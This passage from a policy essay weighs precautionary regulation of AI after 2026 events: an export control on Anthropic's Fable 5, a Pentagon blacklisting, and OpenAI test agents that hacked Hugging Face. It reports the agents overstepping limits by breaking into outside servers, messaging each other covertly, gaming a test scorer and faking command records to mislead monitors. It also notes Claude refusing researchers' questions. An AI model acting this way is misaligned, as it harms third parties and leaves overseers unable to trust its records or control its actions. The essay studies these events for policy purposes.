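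Later events fit the charge better. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he posted that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, in a statement that NDTV Profit (2026) reproduced. Formally he had only withdrawn a licence requirement, but "approve" is accurate, because the company could not sell the model for 18 days and could resume sales only after officials had examined it and were satisfied.

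On the day of the partial relief, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6, at the administration's request, to a small group of partners that Fortune (2026) described as government-approved. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and said this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default". No law required OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best products overnight. The government had a say over GPT-5.6 before its general release, as it would under a preclearance rule.

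Kessler removed some of the remaining ambiguity in July, when a member of the House committee asked him how the government could make the next laboratory come forward for a voluntary review. He answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread, and that laboratories tempted to ignore the route in the June order now know this. Critics such as Londoño had predicted that officials would penalise a company for skipping the review, and Kessler's answer turned that prediction into an official warning.

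### How a licensing law would have differed

Drug approval is the most familiar American licensing system, and Kevin Hassett had cited it as a model in May. The order can be compared to refusing or withdrawing approval for a new drug.

| Protection | Drug licensing | The order against Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The company hears of a proposed refusal and can ask for a hearing | Roughly 90 minutes to comply |
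| Published standard | The law sets out what a company must show about safety and effectiveness | None for imposing, lifting or reimposing the control |
| Evidence | The company submits trial data, and the FDA gives reasons | Spoken evidence at first, by Anthropic's account, and no published findings |
| Appeal | A federal appeals court | No procedure in the letters |
| Equal treatment | Every maker of a new drug faces the same law | One developer, although rival models could produce the reported results |

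The need for speed doesn't explain these differences. American drug law lets the health secretary suspend an approved drug immediately if it poses an imminent hazard to public health, but the secretary must give the maker prompt notice and the chance of an expedited hearing. The government used that power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug linked to deaths. A law on AI models could likewise let officials act on a Friday evening and require them to defend the decision the following week.

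Export law differs most from an ordinary statute in how decisions can be appealed. Congress exempted actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the general law that lets people challenge federal agencies in court. A company in Anthropic's position would have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is much harder than arguing that it had misjudged the evidence. This restriction makes sense when a dispute concerns a shipment of missile parts and the proof is classified, but less sense when it concerns a product with hundreds of millions of users.

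Anthropic still has no published standard to work to. Lutnick's letter of 30 June refers to commitments to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane, which represented Legion in its lawsuit, points out that the detailed terms remain undisclosed and that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change". Almost anything could meet that condition.

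The lack of a standard also makes the government's motives hard to judge. Critics saw a vendetta, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that view by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. But Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Fable 5 repaired and back on general release "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ (2026), and that is what happened. If officials had published a test in advance and Fable 5 had failed it, they could have cited the result to answer their critics.

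### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits on use

Hegseth's remark referred to an older dispute, in which the Pentagon complained that Anthropic's restrictions were too tight. The company had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. In later negotiations, it asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

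On 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using the company's products in their military work. R Street says no American company had been designated one before. A week before the designation, Hegseth had called Claude "exquisite" at a meeting with the company, according to Anthropic's lawsuit as reported in Gulf Times' *Anthropic has strong case against Pentagon blacklisting*.

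Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One statute, a defence procurement law, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national-security system. In August a federal court in California found that Hegseth had misused this law and had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. The court permanently blocked the designation he had made under it.

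The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, refers to "any person" rather than an adversary, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and read ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved. The majority's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential military operation would break its terms of use. The department had skipped procedures the law requires before such a decision, but the majority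 considered the error harmless. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

Anthropic has challenged the ruling. It was still in force on 13 November, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned contractors in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) about the risks of relying on Anthropic's models.

An army has good reason not to depend on software that might refuse a command in the middle of an operation, and it could address that by buying from another supplier. The designation goes further by also restricting what other companies may use on Pentagon work. It penalises a developer for the kind of restraint that safety advocates want, and gives other laboratories that sell to the government a commercial reason to set fewer limits.

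In less than four months, two departments penalised Anthropic, one because its models refused too much and the other because they refused too little. The complaints are compatible, since soldiers and foreign hackers are different users, but together they make it harder to argue that security measures deal only with enemies. In both cases officials used powers usually aimed at hostile outsiders against an American company, and neither court found that the company had acted with hostile intent.

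### A power to block models, and what it would be for

Days before Lutnick's letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a frontier model. Rozenshtein, who quotes the essay, notes that it would allow this only if an outside assessment first found the risks unacceptable and the law protected against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. So the main parties disagreed less about whether the state may stop a dangerous model than about how it should decide, as Loveless also observes. R Street is an exception, since it objects to a government kill switch under any procedure.

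The order got Anthropic to change its product and accept closer supervision within three weeks, probably faster than a regulator with hearings and appeals would have. But the public still can't tell whether the danger was real, and Anthropic can't be sure whether it met a technical standard or repaired a political relationship. Spencer Fane noticed that Lutnick addressed the final letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, rather than Amodei, whom the administration had repeatedly attacked. A decision about software safeguards shouldn't depend on who represents the company, and without a published test nobody can show that this one didn't.

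Everyone involved was arguing about misuse. Lutnick said he feared foreign intelligence services, Sacks said he feared a cyber weapon, and Anthropic's fix was a classifier that checks users' requests. If a model had broken into computers while doing an innocent task, it would not have needed a jailbreak, and its user's nationality would have been irrelevant.

The order may even have briefly set back work on misalignment. Foreign researchers at Anthropic lost the right to use the company's newest models for two weeks. Britain's AI Security Institute, which studies misaligned behaviour and had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, would have needed an American licence to keep testing the model. A similar order against OpenAI would not have stopped its agents from attacking Hugging Face later that summer, because no customer was involved.

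## Whether misalignment can be policed without precautionary rules

National-security measures require an opponent, such as a spy to expel or a smuggler to arrest. When a model breaks into a computer without being told to, there is no such opponent, and the only party a government can bind in advance is the company that trained the model, which is American for most frontier models.

A law can bind developers without being precautionary. It can require them to report incidents, submit to audits or pay for damage, while still letting them train and release what they like. Such duties burden developers less than precautionary rules and are easier to pass, so the case for precaution depends on whether these duties would work in time to prevent irreversible harm. The agent incidents of 2026 are the best evidence so far on that question.

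### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models with reduced safeguards. Agents running on those models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The table combines OpenAI's dates with details from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

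| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage; it makes repairs and resumes its hacking tests |
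| From 11 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity, and investigators connect it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Hugging Face noticed the activity first. According to OpenAI's first public statement (2026), Hugging Face's security team had already stopped it when OpenAI got in touch. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, cites an August talk in which OpenAI said it learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. But people inside OpenAI had seen the warning signs about eight weeks before the company told the public anything. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message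 board or understand what it meant.

The agents were trying to pass a test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. Many agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they had read that the scorer might also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, and the attack didn't raise their scores. The company found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing the systems around them, which may have taught them to do this.

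MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) cites an outside review by the testing organisation METR, which found that more than 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios reported that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack was serious for the two companies, but they could repair the damage.

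Public authorities acted later. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the last week of August, about five weeks after the disclosure, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation on 9 September. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. His request, seven weeks after the disclosure, suggests that those agencies had little power to demand the information themselves.

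OpenAI was not the only company with such incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports four cases in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and mentions testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI, including one that involved Australia's Medicare system. The Medicare case reverses the usual security concern, and an American export control would have protected nobody, because the intruder came from an American laboratory and the system belonged to a friendly foreign government.

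### Repair and prosecution

Responding after the event worked fairly well in July. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and OpenAI shut the research model down, encrypted it and restricted access to it. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). OpenAI already had a working switch, but no one with the authority to use it understood what the agents were doing.

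Investigators also depend on records, and the agents had explored ways to falsify theirs. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent successfully made it look as though it had run different commands from the ones it ran. METR judged the faking small in scale, but a more capable model might do it more thoroughly, and investigators would then have to reconstruct an incident from records the model had altered.

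Prosecutors would struggle to charge anyone over the attack, because the main federal hacking statute requires intent and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended it. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force on "super intelligence". National Law Review (2026) quotes the task force's founding memorandum, which addresses "misuse" by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. A developer could fall into the last group, but only if a prosecutor first established that accidentally letting an agent loose was unlawful.

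Hawley wants to fill this gap. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill making developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. The day before, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley said that under his plan prosecutors could charge a company that knew its agents were capable of criminal conduct and failed to build reasonable safeguards. OpenAI knew that its models could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. A trial would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, and the alert of 27 June would be the prosecution's best evidence.

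The threat of prison may make executives more careful before anything goes wrong. But it only deters people from taking risks they recognise, and the on-call staff in June apparently thought they were dealing with a nuisance.

### Liability and the limits of a company's assets

An advantage of civil liability is that officials need not know which precautions are best, because a company that must pay for the damage it causes has a reason to find the cheapest way of avoiding it. Hawley said of AI agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product," and predicted that developers facing lawsuits would be more careful about training.

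The trouble comes with very large harms, as Ball's example of a $5 trillion cyberattack suggested. Suppose a developer could cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2% to 1% by spending $5 billion on extra care. That would reduce the expected harm from $20 billion to $10 billion, so the spending would be worthwhile for society.

Now suppose the developer has $100 billion in assets. It can't lose more than that however large the disaster is, so its own expected loss falls only from $2 billion to $1 billion. It would be spending $5 billion to save $1 billion, so it declines. A company could make this choice without being malicious or misjudging the risk.

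The care is worthwhile for a company only if 1% of its assets exceeds the $5 billion cost, so it would need assets of more than $500 billion. At the $800 billion that Ball gave for Anthropic, the saving would be $8 billion and the company would pay for the care. Liability may therefore work better on the largest companies than the standard example implies, though not on a smaller laboratory with an equally dangerous model. Even the largest companies must expect victims to identify them and win. If a company with $800 billion thinks the chance of that is 50%, its expected saving falls to $4 billion, which is less than the care costs, and it won't pay either. After the July attack, OpenAI's admission came five days after Hugging Face's announcement and resulted from OpenAI's own investigation.

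Courts could make up some of the shortfall by awarding larger damages for small accidents. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages when a company causes modest harm but risked causing harm too large to insure. In the example, the company could not pay $900 billion of the disaster's damages. If minor accidents of the same kind were ten times as likely as the disaster, each would have to carry an extra penalty of $90 billion to restore the incentive. American courts would be unlikely to allow that, since the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation. Congress could write a different rule for AI, but someone would still have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had not happened, and disagreement over that estimate is why people argue about precaution.

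Hawley's bill also requires proof that the company designed its agent recklessly, which is harder to show than ordinary carelessness. Liability remains a sensible way to handle crashed hospital computers and stolen data. But after a loss of control that nobody could reverse, payment would come too late, even if the company could afford it.

### What California and New York require

Two states have passed laws meant to reveal problems earlier. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow safety plans. These plans must cover risks from models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model evades its human supervisors, so the law addresses misalignment directly. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent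 danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter ordinary deadline of 72 hours after the company determines that an incident has occurred.

Whether the July attack counts under California's definition is debatable. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack arguably fits, because the agents faked some records and OpenAI was testing for hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that the attack came nowhere near the law's threshold for catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

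The length of a reporting deadline matters less than the date it is counted from. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and disclosed this publicly the next day. Counted from 20 July, its report to California would not have been due until early August. Counted from what its staff saw in late May, the report would have been due in mid-June, a month before the attack. A 72-hour limit counted from the alert of 27 June would have expired on 30 June. But in both of these earlier cases, the people who saw the signs didn't recognise them as an incident, and a duty to report can't help with an incident nobody has recognised, except perhaps indirectly, if the prospect of a fine persuaded companies to train staff to recognise incidents.

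Reports also help only if the recipient can act on them. California's emergency office can't order a developer to stop an experiment, and the state's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for these companies. New York came closer to a precautionary rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers dropped the ban when they aligned the act with California's.

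Federal legislation could also override both laws. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft under negotiation in the Senate that would have overridden state AI laws. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would displace only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

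### Audits by invitation

The Trump administration's answer to the summer's incidents is self-policing with outside auditors. In the accord that the president signed with six technology companies on 29 September, the administration asks them to monitor their models' alignment as well as their capabilities, both during training and after release, and to ensure that the models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. That wording fits the July attack much better than the hacking threshold in the June order does. Mascellino notes that the accord also acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

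Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the accord has no penalties, no agency to supervise compliance, and no detailed standard for what the auditors must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies have no common auditor.

Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement about how to treat a model that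 is world-leading but unreliable.

On 3 December members of the Force met the companies and set dates for the promised internal teams, auditors and board meetings, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December each company is also to announce a process for monitoring the alignment of its models "around critical areas", and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place. These are the administration's most concrete steps on misalignment by private developers, but they are deadlines for setting up a process. A company could meet them all and learn in February that its newest model attacks other people's computers, and the accord does not say what must happen then.

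The METR review shows the value and limits of a voluntary audit. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, and METR took no payment for the work. They told the public much that it would not otherwise have known. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the warnings of May and June and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. Hawley complained that the reviewers could not question the model responsible for 95% of the attack activity. He accuses OpenAI of knowing about the rogue behaviour and letting the tests continue. The review can't settle this because the reviewers did not examine what OpenAI knew and when.

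METR has since described what a proper investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the ability to run the models involved, full transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. In the most thorough version, investigators would retrain models with parts of the data removed to find out which parts produced the behaviour. Air-crash investigators have comparable access by law, while AI auditors have it only as long as the client agrees, and the client usually pays for the audit.

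In 2023 the Biden administration collected similar voluntary safety commitments from AI companies. After Trump won the next election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep them, and only a handful would publicly say yes, as it reported in *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Under the pledges, companies had made some progress on attacking their own models to find flaws and on guarding against insider threats, but less on publicly reporting what their systems could do.

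### Tests and safety cases in advance

Hawley has a stronger bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, which has been before the Senate since September 2025. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and would forbid developers to deploy such a model unless they took part, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. The programme would test for loss of control and scheming by the model as well as for weapons risks. But the bill sets no standard that a model has to meet, so officials who found a problem would need some other power, or a new law, to keep the model off the market.

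The two senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, ruled out action before the election, and Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. The bill had not passed by early December, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it before then. The Senate draft that Stan described would have gone further, with a legal duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. By the end of September, its negotiators were no longer sure they could introduce anything before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

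A rule that applies at release would not have covered the July attack, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model that led it. The damage happened while the company was running the kind of hacking test that governments now ask for. Compulsory testing could make such accidents more common if it led laboratories to run more powerful agents with their safeguards reduced. A precautionary rule has to apply before a developer trains a model or sets its agents to work internally if it is to cover this danger.

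A precautionary rule could take the form of an engineer's safety case. Before restarting its tests in July, OpenAI would have had to argue that its agents were unable to break out, that its barriers would hold if they tried, or that they wouldn't try. It could hardly have claimed the first, since the test was meant to find out how capable the agents were. The second was doubtful because agents had already defeated the barriers in May. As for whether they would try, OpenAI found that probing of forbidden systems had become more frequent during one of the research model's training runs, but only when it searched the records after the attack.

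An honest safety case would therefore have failed, provided that its author knew what the team in May had seen. Safety cases are largely meant to collect such knowledge in one document. If the people who let the test continue on 27 June had written the safety case, they might have repeated their own judgement, which is why most proposals want an outsider to read it and be able to refuse approval. The science is so immature that the outsider might not have judged any better. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve, so a regulator would need to check more than those controls before giving approval.

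OpenAI became more cautious voluntarily. It delayed its frontier training runs, set stricter alignment requirements for every stage of a model's life cycle, and now writes of "pacing capabilities when needed". These steps resemble a self-imposed precautionary rule. Its competitors have no obligation to do the same, and OpenAI can drop the rule as soon as it becomes expensive.

The most sweeping proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the capacity to enter secured systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents have already shown this capacity, so the bill's scope depends heavily on whether a model has to meet one of the criteria or all of them.

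### The case against precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under a strong version of the principle, governments must avoid any step that might cause serious harm, but refusing to act may cause serious harm too. Keeping an untested drug off the market protects some patients from its side effects but leaves others without the cure. Taken literally, the principle forbids both approving the drug and withholding it. Sunstein argues that people who think the principle gives clear advice are considering the risks of only one choice.

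Precautionary rules also carry many risks. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to detect the July intrusion and open-source models to reconstruct it. A rule that kept good models from defenders would have made the attack worse, unless it had also stopped OpenAI's test. If AI speeds up medical research, more people could die because of a delay. If a less careful country took the lead, that might be as hard to reverse as an accident.

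False alarms are another drawback. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 models, ten of which are dangerous, with a test that is wrong 1% of the time in each direction. The test will catch nearly all of the ten and also stop about ten harmless ones, so half of the models it blocks will be safe. If only one in the thousand is dangerous, it will stop about ten harmless models for each dangerous one. No existing test of misalignment is known to be close to that accurate. But a rule limited to frontier models would cover far fewer of them. If it applied to 50 models a year, the same error rate would produce a false alarm about once every two years, which the industry could probably tolerate.

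Another objection, made by Sacks, is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep rivals out. Hawley shares the suspicion, though he wants regulation. When AI executives called for government rules in September, he objected that they also wanted an antitrust exemption and a hand in writing the rules. Capture is a real danger, particularly where only the companies understand the technology. But it applies at least as much to voluntary standards, because under the accord the companies meet to write those themselves.

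Sunstein's argument is strong against precaution as a slogan but much less decisive against a particular rule. It shows that officials have to weigh what is lost by waiting, and precaution is sometimes still justified when they do. In the liability example, a rule that cost $5 billion would be worth having if it cut the chance of the $1 trillion disaster by more than half a percentage point. If it cut the chance by only a tenth of a point, it would cost $4 billion more than it could be expected to save. Nobody can say yet which figure is closer for misaligned AI. Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophes, including ones whose probability nobody can estimate, so long as officials also consider what the precautions cost.

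Supporters of precaution can show that compensation, prosecution and repair all fail once a harm is irreversible, but they can't yet show how likely such a harm is, or that a safety case would prevent it. The July attack gives them some support, because it shows that a leading laboratory can see warning signs and carry on. It also supports their opponents, because the first widely known attack by runaway agents was recoverable and led to changes at OpenAI within weeks. If failures get worse gradually, governments can learn from the early ones, but that is no reassurance to someone who expects the first really serious failure to leave no chance of recovery.

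### Building the power to act later

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) tries to avoid choosing between these forecasts. Its essay "Radical Optionality", by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, argues that some policies would increase safety considerably while hindering innovation little, and that governments should adopt those aggressively and put off the ones that would hinder it more. The argument rests partly on the assumptions the essay used against Ball's case for waiting, that the future is uncertain and that institutions take time to build. It also assumes that a technology this important to national security will need some government oversight in any case (LawAI 2026).

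That assumption is a national-security argument for a domestic regulator, and many people who reject "AI safety" could accept it. After the summer's incidents, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold said that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". He asked for compulsory incident reports backed by a power to investigate, more visibility into how laboratories use their models internally, and a government response planned in advance. These measures would not make developers wait for permission, but they would have given an official the right, in July, to ask what had happened in May.

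LawAI has also suggested a way to pass a stricter law now but delay its effect. Under an "automatability trigger", a rule would come into force only once AI systems could do most of the work of complying with it. In the sample text, an automated system would have to determine whether the rule covers a model, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each, for no more than $10,000 per model. Supporters of regulation would agree to wait in exchange for opponents committing to accept it later. The low cost would also protect small companies, which partly addresses the worry about capture.

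The trigger works for misalignment only if it becomes possible to check models cheaply before they are too dangerous to leave unchecked. LawAI reasons that systems not yet able to automate compliance probably pose less risk, at least where risk grows with general ability. That may be true of weapons knowledge, but misalignment could get worse while the means of detecting it lagged behind, and the rule would then not be in force during the years it was written for. LawAI also concedes that a hostile administration could delay declaring that the conditions had been met.

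The FRONTIER Act has a simpler reserve power, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Because it covers internal use, this power could have applied to OpenAI's research model, but only if the Secretary had known about the model's behaviour and judged it catastrophic. In early July, nobody senior at OpenAI seems to have known about the behaviour, so the power would depend on better reporting. The Commerce Department also sent Anthropic the Fable 5 letter, so companies will want the statute to set the standard of proof and the route of appeal.

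Building capacity first improves the chance that officials will use their options well, but they still have to decide when to use them. A government with excellent information and full legal powers might hesitate to halt a popular product, or a project it thought China was about to match. If the warning signs are as ambiguous as they were in June, it will have to act on evidence well short of proof, and stopping a model on that basis is a precautionary decision whatever the law calls it.

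The next Congress may provide some of the groundwork. Democrats won both chambers in November, and the reworked FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reported that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped the parties could find common ground on "addressing catastrophic risk". But Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes there. Any bill will also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
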